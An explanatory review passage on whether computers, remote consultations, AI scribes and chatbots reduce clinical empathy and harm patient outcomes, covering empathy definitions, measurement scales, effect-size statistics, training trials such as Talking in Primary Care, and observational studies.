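# Does digital and AI-mediated healthcare erode empathy between clinicians and patients, and the health outcomes that depend on it?

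## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Clinical empathy means understanding a patient's situation and feelings, communicating that understanding, and acting on it helpfully. Computers, telephones, video links and artificial intelligence (AI) now shape much of the contact between patients and clinicians. Some clinicians, researchers and religious leaders fear that this is making care impersonal and harming patients' health. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, warns that replacing the relationship between patient and clinician with AI would make care impersonal and could worsen the loneliness of being ill. It is hopeful about AI that supports the relationship, for example by helping with diagnosis or reaching isolated people. In an address that the Vatican (2025) published that November, Pope Leo XIV said that devices "must never detract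 from the personal relationship" between patients and those who care for them.

### One consultation, changed four ways

Suppose a 58-year-old man sees his family doctor about headaches that began in the spring. The doctor notices him turning his wedding ring as he talks and asks how things are at home. He says his wife has moved out and he is sleeping badly. After a pause, he adds that he stopped taking his blood pressure tablets in April because they made him dizzy. The doctor says it sounds like an exhausting few months, checks that she has the order of events right, measures his blood pressure and suggests a different tablet.

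With a computer on the desk, the doctor types while the patient talks, and she may miss the ring because she is looking at the screen. But the record also shows that he hasn't collected any tablets since April, which he might have been too embarrassed to mention.

A remote consultation is one with a human clinician by telephone, video or written message. By telephone, the clinician can't see the patient's face or his ring, but she can still hear him pause. On video she can see his face, but perhaps not his hands. In either case he doesn't have to take a morning off work, but nobody can measure his blood pressure unless he owns a cuff.

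An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It lets the doctor look at the patient throughout, but the doctor has to check the draft afterwards, and the patient may not like being recorded.

Finally, he could skip the doctor and, at midnight, type his symptoms into a patient-facing chatbot, an AI system that talks with patients directly. It answers in seconds and asks about sleep and stress. If he mentions his wife, it will probably acknowledge that. Clinicians monitor some chatbots, but if none is monitoring this one, nobody learns that he has stopped taking his tablets. A drafted reply is a middle option in which AI writes an answer to a patient's message and a clinician reviews and sends it.

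These tools differ greatly in what they take away. A scribe removes no human contact, a desktop computer draws the doctor's attention away from the patient, a telephone call removes sight and touch, and an unsupervised chatbot removes the clinician. The differences are large enough that a finding about one tool is weak evidence about the others.

### Where the debate began

The complaint is older than this software. *The Dehumanising of Clinical Care*, an essay on medicine's "empathy deficit", traces it to 1927, when a physician named Peabody called interest in humanity an essential quality of the clinician. It also cites a later writer, Spiro, who observed that doctors who used to listen to patients now looked at a screen.

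*Overthrowing barriers to empathy in healthcare*, a 2017 paper by Jeremy Howick and Sian Rees of the Oxford Empathy Programme, shaped the debate about empathy in digital healthcare, although it was mostly not about technology. According to Mad in America's *The Need for Empathy-Based Medicine*, which quotes the paper at length, Howick and Rees argued that evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing treatments by the results of research, had drawn attention to "tests, treatments and targets" while the therapeutic value of the encounter between clinician and patient got lost. They wrote that practitioners usually have empathy but work in a system "that values targets over people". They wanted a new paradigm, empathy-based medicine, which would treat empathic communication as an intervention in its own right.

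Technology was part of their remedy. Patients could give basic information by email or on a device in the waiting room, which would cut the clinician's paperwork. The doctor could turn the screen so both can see it, and use it to show the risks of each treatment. The Royal Society of Medicine's press notice for the paper, *Technology should be used to boost empathy-based medicine* (2017), also includes Howick's caution that a screen can become a barrier, and that understanding of "when a machine will do" was at an early stage.

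Six years later, the positions had hardened somewhat, but evidence was still lacking. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 45 papers, many of them opinion pieces or ethical analyses. It found both hope that AI will free time for patients and fear that health systems will use any saved time to push more patients through, but "very little concrete evidence" about which is happening.

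### What clinical empathy includes

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "empathy" to the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling-into", which the philosopher Robert Vischer coined in 1873 for the way a viewer projects himself into a work of art. English had "empathy" by 1909, but the word didn't take on its modern sense of putting oneself in another person's shoes until the late 1940s. Outside medicine, it now usually means both understanding and sharing someone's feelings, whereas in healthcare it usually means understanding those feelings and communicating that understanding, without necessarily sharing them.

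Howick and Rees defined clinical empathy as trying to understand the patient's situation, feelings and perspective; communicating that understanding and checking that it is accurate; and acting on it helpfully. A later review of definitions found six common components, which *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* (Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues, 2026) lists as exploring, understanding, shared understanding, feeling, therapeutic action and maintaining boundaries. Most of them appear in the headache consultation. The doctor explores when she asks about home, and understands when she sees that the tablets, the sleep and the separation are connected. She communicates this by telling him and letting him correct her, and she acts on it by changing the tablet.

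The disputed part of empathy's definition is whether it includes feeling. *Engaging otherness* presents Mohammadreza Hojat's definition as the prevalent one in healthcare. Hojat calls empathy predominantly cognitive, an understanding "rather than feeling" of the patient's experiences, with the capacity to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. One reason for leaving emotion out is that it may cloud clinical judgement. *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* (Bennett-Weston and Howick, 2025) reports interviews with eight patients and eight practitioners, who wanted the clinician to feel something, but not the same thing as the patient and not too much. One patient recalled ending up "therapeutically helping the person who's supposed to be helping me". The claim that machines cannot be empathic depends a good deal on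 how much weight feeling deserves.

The people in those interviews also agreed that empathy has to be visible. A doctor who is moved but gives no sign of it has not been empathic from the patient's point of view. The signs they named included eye contact, nodding, facing the patient, repeating the patient's words and sometimes touch. Most of these depend on the patient seeing the doctor, which makes the worry about remote care somewhat plausible even before anyone has collected data.

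Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with empathy:

- **Sympathy**, as patients describe it, is feeling sorry for someone without much understanding of what they are going through.
- **Compassion** involves, at the least, awareness of suffering and acting to relieve it, according to *More than a feeling?*. It overlaps heavily with clinical empathy, but a patient who is weighing up a vaccination may need understanding without suffering at all.
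- **Trust** is the patient's willingness to rely on the clinician. It can rest on competence or reputation as well as on kindness.
- **Satisfaction** is the patient's verdict on the visit, and a long wait or a refused antibiotic can spoil it.

*Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance* reports that patients who rated their physician as more empathic also tended to be more satisfied and more trusting. These outcomes are still worth measuring separately. *Effect of facemasks on empathy and relational continuity*, a randomised trial in primary care, measured empathy, satisfaction and patient enablement separately. Enablement is how far a consultation leaves a patient able to understand and cope with an illness.

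### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe empathy directly, so most studies measure perceived empathy, which is how empathic a clinician or system seems to a patient or other rater, regardless of what the clinician or system feels. The results depend heavily on who does the rating.

The best-known patient questionnaire on empathy is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure, which its developers validated in 2004. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists its ten items. Patients rate how well the clinician put them at ease, let them tell their story, listened, took an interest in them as a person, understood their concerns, showed care and compassion, was positive, explained things, helped them take control and involved them in decisions. Each item is scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals range from 10 to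 50. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the developers regard the first six items as mainly about the emotional side of empathy and the other four as about thinking and behaviour.

The CARE Measure rightly relies on patients to rate empathy, but it has limits. Scores bunch near the top. Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, found a mean of 42.8 out of 50 among 945 patients of 51 physicians in Brazil, which leaves little room for an improvement to show. A second patient scale in the same study correlated with the CARE Measure at only 0.56 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so two instruments meant to measure patients' views of empathy share only about a third of their variation. Patients can also report only whether they felt understood, so a warm doctor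 who misunderstood what a patient said about their tablets could still score 50.

**Clinicians.** On the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, physicians rate how far they agree with 20 statements, mostly about the cognitive side of empathy. The scale is convenient, but its scores seem to have little to do with what patients notice. In the Brazilian study, the correlation between physicians' total Jefferson scores and their patients' CARE scores was 0.01, although with only 51 physicians, a true correlation of up to nearly 0.3 would still fit the data. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* covered 86 trainees and 566 patients and found only one significant correlation, a weak one of 0.24 between a Jefferson subscale and a patient scale. A survey in which doctors report feeling less empathic since their hospital went digital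 is therefore poor evidence about the empathy their patients receive.

A **proxy rater** scores a conversation or reply without being the patient it was meant for. Research on chatbots relies heavily on proxy raters. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) gathered 15 studies comparing chatbots with human professionals, and 14 of them used unvalidated measures, mostly single questions about written text. The wording also varied. One study asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, another asked about "empathy or bedside manner", and another asked about compassion. Proxy raters are not waiting for the answer themselves, can't hear a voice or see a face, and never find out whether the advice helped. Their scores therefore mostly miss the part of clinical empathy that consists of taking action.

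A single question can be a reasonable measure of empathy. Bennett-Weston and colleagues' RATE scale is one question with five possible answers, in a text and a picture version. Among 521 patients, the text version correlated with the CARE Measure at 0.84 and the picture version at 0.76. The chatbot studies used questions that had not been checked in this way, and the ratings did not come from the patients. The observer version of RATE has not yet been validated.

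### Reading the numbers

Studies use many different scales, so reviewers need a common unit, usually the standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the Brazilian data, patients gave a mean CARE score of 43.5 in the private sector and 38.2 in the public sector. The difference is 5.3 points and the standard deviation within the groups is about 7.5, so the SMD is about 0.7.

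An SMD is hard to picture, but it converts into a probability. Pick one person at random from each group. If scores are normally distributed (the bell curve) with equal spread, the chance that the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score is

Φ(SMD/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The √2 comes in because the difference between two randomly chosen scores varies more than a single score does, by exactly that factor. An SMD of 0 gives 50%, a coin toss. An SMD of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%. For the Brazilian patients the figure is about 69%: a random private patient would outscore a random public one roughly seven times in ten. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on this statistic, uses human height as its example. The SMD between young American men and women is about 2, and a random man is taller than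 a random woman 92% of the time.

The conversion is approximate for the CARE Measure because its scores bunch at the top of the scale and so do not follow a bell curve. The SMD also depends on the spread of scores, so the same five-point gap gives a larger SMD in a group of patients who give similar scores.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a patient taking the tablets, studies often report an odds ratio. The odds in a group are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. Odds are different from probabilities. In an example from Cochrane (2018), 5 of 20 vodka drinkers get a headache, so the risk is 25% but the odds are 5 to 15. Doubling those odds would raise the risk to 40%, not 50%.

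### The worry as an argument

Put as a chain of causes, the worry runs like this:

1. Digital tools reduce or replace human contact between patients and clinicians.
2. Less human contact means less empathy.
3. Less empathy means that patients trust their clinicians less, tell them less and follow treatment less faithfully.
4. Patients' health therefore suffers.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test the first step, that tools reduce contact, by timing conversations and tracking where the doctor looks, with and without the tool. If doctors with an AI scribe spend more of the visit facing their patients, the first step is false for scribes, though it may still be true for chatbots.

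The cleanest way to test whether less contact lowers empathy is to randomly assign patients to more or less contact and then have them fill in the CARE Measure. The facemask trial did this with a physical barrier instead of a digital one. Clearly lower scores in the group with less contact would support the claim. Equal scores in a trial large enough to detect a meaningful difference would count against it, as would higher scores for a tool with no human involved.

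The link from empathy to trust, disclosure and adherence (following the treatment as agreed) is harder to test, because correlations can mislead. In the study of patient perceptions above, physicians who recommended preventive tests got higher empathy ratings. Empathic doctors may think ahead, or patients may read a recommended test as a sign of caring. Trials that train some clinicians in empathy and not others can separate such explanations, provided that the training changes what patients experience. If it does and patients behave no differently, that is evidence against the link.

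Testing the last step requires measuring health itself, such as blood pressure, pain, complications and deaths. A man who hides that he has stopped his tablets may later have a stroke, but a small average drop in adherence need not produce a detectable drop in health, because effects tend to shrink along a chain like this. As an invented example, a tool might lower empathy by 0.3 standard deviations, with each standard deviation of lost empathy lowering adherence by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost adherence lowering health by 0.3. In a simple linear chain these effects multiply, so health would fall by 0.027 standard deviations, which almost no trial could detect.

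The conclusion depends on every link, so the argument fails if any one of them is false, even if the others are true. If telephone calls turn out to be as empathic as visits, the argument fails for telephones, though cold care could still harm people. If empathy turns out not to improve health, screens may still make medicine colder, and patients could reasonably mind that for its own sake. A false link would not show that the technology is safe either, because a telephone call can also do harm in ways unrelated to empathy, such as when a clinician misses a lump that a physical examination could have found.

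## Does a clinician's empathy improve patients' health?

Randomised trials suggest that more empathic clinicians make patients feel slightly better. The evidence that they improve physical health is weaker, and much of it comes from studies that compare existing doctors instead of randomly assigning patients to more or less empathic care.

### How empathy could affect health

A patient who feels understood may say more, and the diagnosis may depend on it. The man with headaches mentioned that he had stopped taking his tablets only after his doctor asked about home. Howick, in *Empathy makes you a better doctor*, argues that doctors who lack empathy don't get the whole story, which can lead to errors in diagnosis and then in treatment. Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, suggest that some patients with chronic pain express emotional distress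 as physical pain, and that they may be more willing to discuss their troubles with an empathic doctor, who can then treat the right problem.

Empathy may also make patients more willing to follow advice. *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care* reports interviews with people with osteoarthritis, some of whom watched empathic and neutral versions of filmed consultations. Participants linked empathy with trust, and one said of the empathic clinician that "you felt you could talk to her". Trust matters because patients carry out most treatment at home, where nobody checks whether they take their tablets or do their exercises.

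Empathy may also improve health by lowering anxiety. *Connections Between Empathy, Therapeutic Attitude and Efficacy* lists reduced stress among the benefits of empathic communication, along with better diagnoses and higher adherence. Less anxiety is a benefit in itself, and a calmer patient may also take in more of what the doctor says.

Finally, a clinician can change what a patient expects. If she says confidently that a treatment usually helps, the patient may expect less pain and so feel less. In laboratory experiments, positive expectations reduce reported pain and measurably affect the body's own opioid system, as Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) note in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*. But this effect depends more on optimism than on empathy, since a doctor can encourage a patient she has completely misunderstood.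 The CARE Measure includes an item on being positive, so it partly measures optimism as well as empathy.

These routes should affect different outcomes, and at different times. Changed expectations should affect reported symptoms within days, whereas better adherence might take months to change a blood test result. Better diagnosis would spare a few patients a serious error, which would barely change the average outcome across several hundred people. A trial that measures pain two weeks after a consultation can therefore miss much of what empathy might do.

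### What trials of empathy training found

The best-known estimate comes from a 2018 review by Howick and colleagues. It pooled seven randomised trials that compared patients whose clinicians were trained in empathy, or told to be empathic, with patients whose clinicians were not. The SMD was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.03). A negative value means the empathy group had less pain, anxiety or other trouble. By the conversion formula, a random patient from the empathy group had about a 55% chance of doing better than a random patient from the other group, with a confidence interval of 51% to 59%.

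Smith, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, went back to the seven trials to see what the clinicians had learned to do. The trials differed a great deal:

| Clinicians | Patients | Comparison | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acupuncturists, US | Irritable bowel syndrome, sham acupuncture | First consultation under 5 minutes, limited relationship | −0.52 |
| GPs, UK | Adults seeing their GP | Untrained GPs | −0.35 |
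| GPs, France | Osteoarthritis of the knee or hip | Untrained GPs | −0.19 |
| Oncologists, Japan | Cancer patients hearing bad news | Untrained oncologists | −0.16 |
| Interviewer with a psychology background, Sweden | Nursing staff with back pain | Interview without validation | −0.13 |
| Anaesthetists, France | Gynaecological day-surgery patients | Neutral visit, 5 minutes shorter | −0.02 |
| Acupuncture practitioners, UK | Chronic pain, real or placebo acupuncture | Non-empathic consultation | +0.16 |

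Much of the average comes from the top two rows. The British GP trial measured satisfaction rather than health. In the American trial, patients in the empathy group got a much longer first consultation, so time and attention could explain the result as well as empathy could. The unweighted average of the other five trials is about −0.07, though this is a rough figure because it counts small and large trials equally.

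The training also covered more than empathy. Five of the seven programmes taught clinicians to explain the treatment, three taught reassurance, and two gave patients more time. Explaining a treatment well might count as clinical empathy under a broad definition that includes acting helpfully, but it could improve adherence by itself, even if the doctor is rather cold.

The 2018 review does not show whether the benefits last because, as Licciardone and colleagues point out, its trials often measured outcomes right after the encounter and never more than three weeks later. In a University of Oxford statement, the review's research team called the benefit "relatively small" and asked for larger, high-quality trials. In trials where clinicians gave patients positive messages about treatment, the review's pooled SMD for mostly pain-related outcomes was larger, at −0.43. If that difference is real,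 positive messages may relieve pain more than empathy does.

Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) used stricter criteria in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*. They accepted only trials that measured health, either objectively (such as blood pressure) or on a validated scale (such as pain). They excluded satisfaction and adherence as outcomes, as well as any trial in which one group got more time with the clinician. Thirteen trials qualified, covering diabetes, osteoarthritis, asthma, high blood pressure, smoking and other problems. The pooled SMD was 0.11 in favour of a better relationship (p = 0.02), which converts to a 53% chance that a random patient from the better-relationship group would have a better outcome than a random patient from the comparison group.

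Very little of that evidence concerns empathy itself. Most of the clinicians learned communication skills or motivational interviewing, a way of helping patients find their own reasons to change. Only one trial, the British acupuncture trial that also appears in the table, set out to vary empathic care, and the empathic consultations did slightly worse. Eight of the thirteen trials also included extras such as leaflets, coaching for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors. Kelley and colleagues regard only the other five as pure tests of the clinician-patient relationship.

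One defense of empathy's small effect is that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years has a standardized mean difference (SMD) of only 0.06. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing small effects, but it makes empathy's effect look more important than it is. Because heart attacks are rare, a tiny SMD can reflect a large proportional reduction in a potentially fatal event, whereas an SMD of 0.11 on a pain score is just a small change in pain.

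*The Effect of Practitioner Empathy on Patient Satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 randomised trials with 80 practitioners and 1,986 patients. Every trial suggested that empathy made patients more satisfied, but the trials reported too little for the reviewers to estimate the overall size of the effect. The reviewers judged five trials to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other nine. The trials also averaged fewer than six practitioners each, so one unusually likeable doctor in the trained group can produce a difference that has nothing to do with the training.

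Training clinicians to show more empathy does not always change much for patients. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a systematic review, describes a Belgian trial with 80 members of radiotherapy teams. Some took a 38-hour communication course and the rest went on a waiting list. The trained staff showed empathy about four times as often in conversations with actors playing patients, but the effects on real patients were less consistent.

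### The Talking in Primary Care trial

Talking in Primary Care (TIP), a large trial in ordinary practice, was designed to fix many of these problems. It followed patients for six months, and they reported on both their own health and their clinician's empathy.

Bishop and colleagues recruited 53 general practices in England and Wales and randomly assigned 25 to training and 28 to usual care. They randomised whole practices because trained clinicians might otherwise have passed on what they had learned to untrained colleagues. The 233 participating practitioners were mostly GPs but also included physiotherapists, nurses and others, and 115 of them were in the training group.

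The training was an online course called EMPathicO, with modules on clinical empathy, "realistic optimism" and using both with osteoarthritis patients. Practitioners then reflected on their own consultations and set goals. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 111 of the 115 worked through all three modules.

Of the 1,682 patients, 806 were consulting about muscle, bone or joint pain that they rated at least 4 out of 10, and the other 876 were consulting about anything else. Among the 806 patients with pain, 367 attended practices in the training group and 439 attended practices giving usual care. Patients did not know that some clinicians had taken a course, and clinicians did not know which patients were in the trial. Patients who knew their doctor had just had empathy training might look for it, which could affect their questionnaire answers.

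In its entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Talking in Primary Care* (2022), the team predicted less pain and better enablement among patients with pain, and better enablement among the others. None of this happened:

| Outcome | Difference, training minus usual care | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over six months (0 to 10, lower is better) | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.31 |
| Enablement, pain group (seven-point scale) | 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
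| Enablement, other patients (seven-point scale) | −0.12 | −0.32 to 0.07 |
| CARE score, pain group (10 to 50) | −0.49 | −2.82 to 1.84 |

The intervals are 97.5% for the first two rows and 95% for the others. Satisfaction in the pain group averaged 5.0 out of 7 in both arms.

Training had no detectable effect on pain, and the estimate is fairly precise. At the favourable end of the interval, training lowered pain by 0.19 points, well short of the one point that the team had taken as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The interval also excludes the effect from the earlier trials. Pain scores during follow-up had a standard deviation of roughly 2, so their SMD of 0.18 would be a drop of nearly 0.4 points, about twice the largest benefit in the interval.

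The CARE result matters most for the causal argument. Patients of trained clinicians gave a mean score of 39.2, and patients of untrained clinicians gave 39.6. Because patients noticed no difference, TIP did not really test whether empathy improves health. The trial is good evidence that a short online course for volunteers does not reduce patients' pain, but it is weak evidence, in either direction, about what would happen if patients did experience more empathy.

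Eight weeks after training, the practitioners rated their confidence in conveying empathy 0.78 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than the control group did, and most of that gain remained at 34 weeks. Teasdale, Dewar-Haggart and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed methods evaluation of using the ‘EMPathicO’ communication skills e-learning*, interviewed 16 of the practitioners before anyone knew the trial's results. They were enthusiastic about the course, and the paper's title quotes a description of it as "a super weapon". Most of those who took it reported changing their consultations.

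Bishop and colleagues consider five explanations for the null result:

- **Practitioners may not have used the techniques well.** The team doubts this because practitioners described using them. But the patients' scores did not move, so this explanation deserves more weight than the team gives it.
- **Only about 38% of eligible practitioners in each practice took part.** Patients may have seen untrained colleagues later on. If so, a difference should have appeared in the first week and then faded, and it never appeared.
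- **Scores may have had little room to rise.** The clinicians were volunteers and may already have been good at this. On the other hand, their patients' CARE scores were close to the average of 40.5 in an earlier review of 64 studies.
- **Long-standing pain may not respond to a ten-minute conversation.** Much of the evidence for large effects comes from pain that researchers induced in a laboratory, or from acute pain.
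- **The rest of the system may have cancelled out the benefit.** Patients described a struggle to get appointments and referrals, which could quickly undo the effect of one kind consultation.

EMPathicO borrowed material from the training in the British GP trial that had an SMD of −0.35, in which doctors filmed their consultations and watched themselves. *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package* recommended making filming optional after practitioners objected to compulsory filming. The team did so, and only three practitioners in the full trial chose to film their consultations. Doctors may find it unpleasant to watch themselves fail to look at a patient, but this may be what makes the training work.

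TIP also does not represent all patients. The practices that kept records invited about 24,000 patients, and roughly one in eleven responded. TIP excluded people in severe distress or with a terminal illness, for whom empathy may matter most.

Bishop and colleagues also calculate a 97% probability that the training is cost-effective for patients with pain, despite the null result. The course cost only 42 pence per patient, so even small and uncertain gains are enough to make it appear cost-effective. Treatment costs were £104 lower in the training group and quality of life was very slightly higher, but both differences are compatible with chance, so the 97% is not evidence that the training made anyone healthier.

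### Why observational studies look more impressive

Hojat, Louis and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients*, studied 891 patients of 29 family physicians. They took each patient's latest result for haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Good blood sugar control was found in 56% of patients whose physicians scored high on the Jefferson Scale, compared with 40% of patients whose physicians scored low, an odds ratio of about 1.9. This converts to an approximate SMD of 0.36 (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio multiplied by √3/π), twice the figure from the empathy trials. LDL cholesterol results were also better among patients of high-scoring physicians.

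Stefano Del Canale and colleagues then studied a much larger group, 20,961 people with diabetes in Parma, Italy, and their 242 primary care doctors. Patients whose doctors scored high on the Jefferson Scale had better outcomes, according to a summary by the American College of Physicians, *Physician empathy associated with outcomes for diabetes patients* (2012). HealthDay's *Diabetes outcome better for patients with empathetic docs* reports that the researchers measured outcomes by counting cases of diabetic coma and two other dangerous blood sugar disturbances among patients admitted to hospital in 2009.

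A strength of these two studies is that neither relied on patients' ratings. A laboratory measured blood sugar, hospital codes recorded complications, and doctors filled in the empathy questionnaire, so a cheerful patient could not have raised both the empathy scores and the health results.

The link between empathy and health could be confounded by a third factor that affects both. Doctors who score high on the Jefferson Scale may also be better organised, follow guidelines more closely or work in areas where patients can afford good food. With only 29 physicians in the American study, a few such doctors could account for much of the gap. Jefferson scores also had almost no relation to patients' ratings in the Brazilian study. If patients can't tell which doctors score high, it is hard to see how the doctors' empathy could be winning their trust or getting them to talk. The scale may instead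 measure something else about a doctor, such as conscientiousness, that improves diabetes care in some other way.

Licciardone and colleagues avoided that problem by asking 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain to rate their doctors on the CARE Measure, then following the patients for a year. The researchers called doctors who scored 30 or more "very empathic" and the rest "slightly empathic". Over the year, after adjustment for age, education, smoking, other illnesses and treatment, average pain was 6.3 out of 10 with very empathic doctors and 6.7 with slightly empathic ones. Disability scores were 14.9 and 16.8 out of 24. Across all the outcomes, which also included sleep, fatigue and depression, the SMDs ranged from 0.21 to 0.30.

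Those figures are a little larger than the trials', but they compare two groups of doctors whose mean CARE scores were 43.7 and 20.6, a gap of 23 points, or about two standard deviations. Each additional CARE point was associated with only 0.014 points less pain. So even if the whole association is causal, a doctor's score would have to fall from near the top of the scale to well below the middle to add a third of a point to patients' pain.

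There are also good reasons to doubt that the whole association is causal. One is reverse causation, in which patients' health affects how they rate their doctor's empathy. A patient whose back has improved may feel grateful, and a patient in constant pain may conclude that the doctor doesn't care. In this study, the gap between the groups existed at the start and did not clearly widen over the following year, though one might expect it to if empathy were steadily helping. The data also fit the explanation given by Licciardone and colleagues, which is that these patients had often been seeing the same doctor already, so the benefit may have come before the study began. For the same reason, they chose not to adjust for how much pain patients had at the start.

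Another problem is that the same patient rated both the doctor and the outcome. A depressed patient may rate the doctor, their pain and their sleep harshly, while an agreeable one may rate them all generously. The scores will then correlate even if the doctor has no effect on the outcome. Depression was somewhat more common in the "slightly empathic" group (62% against 55%), and although the researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses, they could not adjust for temperament. The problem is worst when the two questions are nearly the same. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, a study of telephone and face-to-face visits, found that the odds of being satisfied were 20 to 36 times higher among patients who gave high CARE scores than among those who gave low ones, which probably means that the questionnaires overlap.

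The same caution applies to a 2009 study of the common cold described in *Shared decision making*, a review on asthma care. Patients who gave their clinician the highest CARE scores had milder and shorter colds. But patients with mild colds may have given higher scores because they were in a better mood when the questionnaire arrived.

Licciardone and colleagues also report that empathy was more strongly linked with good outcomes than opioids, surgery or non-drug treatments were. This is the least convincing part of the study. Patients on opioids reported more pain than other patients, presumably because doctors prescribe opioids to people in more pain, not because opioids cause back pain. The link between empathy and outcomes could also be misleading, so it makes little sense to rank empathy against opioids.

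Randomisation deals with these problems because it spreads grateful, gloomy and well-off patients evenly between the groups. A null result from TIP, despite its limits, should therefore count for more than a larger association in a cohort. *A price tag on clinical empathy?* (Howick, Mittoo and colleagues, 2020) cites trials showing less pain, more satisfaction and better quality of life, but relies on observational studies for its claims about safety and mortality, so the most dramatic benefits it claims rest on a weaker kind of evidence.

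### What a loss of empathy might cost

None of these studies used a screen or a chatbot to reduce empathy. They support the worry about technology only if we can infer what patients would lose with less empathy from what they gain with more.

Suppose that training raises empathy by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) and improves outcomes by 0.18 SD, entirely through the increase in empathy. Each SD of empathy then improves outcomes by 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36 SD, so a technology that lowered empathy by 0.5 SD would worsen outcomes by about 0.18 SD. If pain scores were as spread out as those in TIP, that would be nearly 0.4 points out of 10. A smaller loss of empathy, 0.2 SD, would worsen outcomes by about 0.07 SD, and a trial would need around 3,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change in outcomes.

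The 0.5 SD is a guess. Training trials report gains of about that size, but on measures completed by students and clinicians or scored by observers, which may not match what patients notice. In TIP, the interval for patients' CARE scores included gains of at most 0.17 SD. If training raises perceived empathy by less than 0.5 SD, each unit of empathy must have an effect greater than 0.36 to produce the same benefit, and losing it would do more harm than the illustration implies.

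The 0.18 estimate is also uncertain, and it probably overstates the effect on health. Its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32, one of the seven trials measured satisfaction, and the much larger TIP trial found no benefit. As a rough check, a fall of half an SD in CARE scores in the back pain cohort was associated with about 0.08 points more pain, or 0.04 SD. That is less than a quarter of the illustration's figure, even though confounding and the fact that patients rated both empathy and pain would be expected to inflate the association.

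The assumption that training works only through empathy is the least plausible, because the programmes also taught explanation and reassurance and sometimes added time. If those contributed to the effect, a loss of empathy alone would worsen outcomes by less than 0.18 SD. A technology that also cut explanations short could do more harm.

The calculation also assumes that losing empathy harms patients as much as gaining it helps them. Four of the seven trials bear on this, because their comparison groups saw clinicians who were deliberately neutral, brief or unsympathetic, but their results range from −0.52 to +0.16, too mixed to test the assumption. The back pain study suggests that differences at the bottom of the scale may matter most. When Licciardone and colleagues lowered the dividing line to a CARE score of 20, so that the lower group contained only the doctors whom patients rated worst,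 the adjusted difference in fatigue grew to 0.46 SD. Going from good to excellent may do little for patients, while going from poor to dreadful may do real damage. In that case, a technology that makes a warm doctor slightly less warm would do little harm, and the main concern would be patients whose care was already cold.

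## Do computers take clinicians' attention from patients, and does AI give it back?

Patients who watch filmed consultations find a doctor much less compassionate when the doctor uses a computer. Patients in real clinics seem to mind the computer far less. AI scribes, which take over much of the typing, save clinicians a few minutes a day and seem to leave them less exhausted, but so far there is little sign that patients notice a difference.

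### The same consultation with and without a computer

During visits, doctors often read and type in the patient's electronic health record, which holds notes, test results and prescriptions. In *Effects of examination room computer on cancer patients perception of physician's compassion*, Haider, Tanco and colleagues tried to isolate the computer's effect by showing 120 people with advanced cancer two three-minute films of a doctor talking to a patient. The script was the same in both films, but the doctor used a computer in only one. MDedge's *Cancer patients prefer no computer at physician visit* (2017) reports that two actors each filmed both versions, repeating the same gestures and expressions.

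Patients who first saw the film without the computer gave the doctor a median compassion score of 9, on a scale where 0 is best and 50 is worst. Those who first saw the film with the computer gave a median of 20. They also rated the doctor's communication and professionalism worse. After seeing both films, 72% of patients preferred the doctor without the computer. Judging by the spread of the scores, the SMD for compassion is about 0.7, though this is a rough estimate because the scores are skewed. That is similar to the gap between private and public patients in the Brazilian CARE data.

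Lost eye contact probably doesn't explain all of this. *Docs Behind Screen Seen as Less Compassionate* (Ingram, 2018) reports that the doctor in the other film also took notes, on a notepad, and that the doctor at the computer broke eye contact as little as possible. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told the reporter it was worth asking why patients react so differently to scribbling and tapping. Perhaps patients can tell roughly what a doctor with a pen is doing, but not whether a doctor at a keyboard is writing about them or answering an email.

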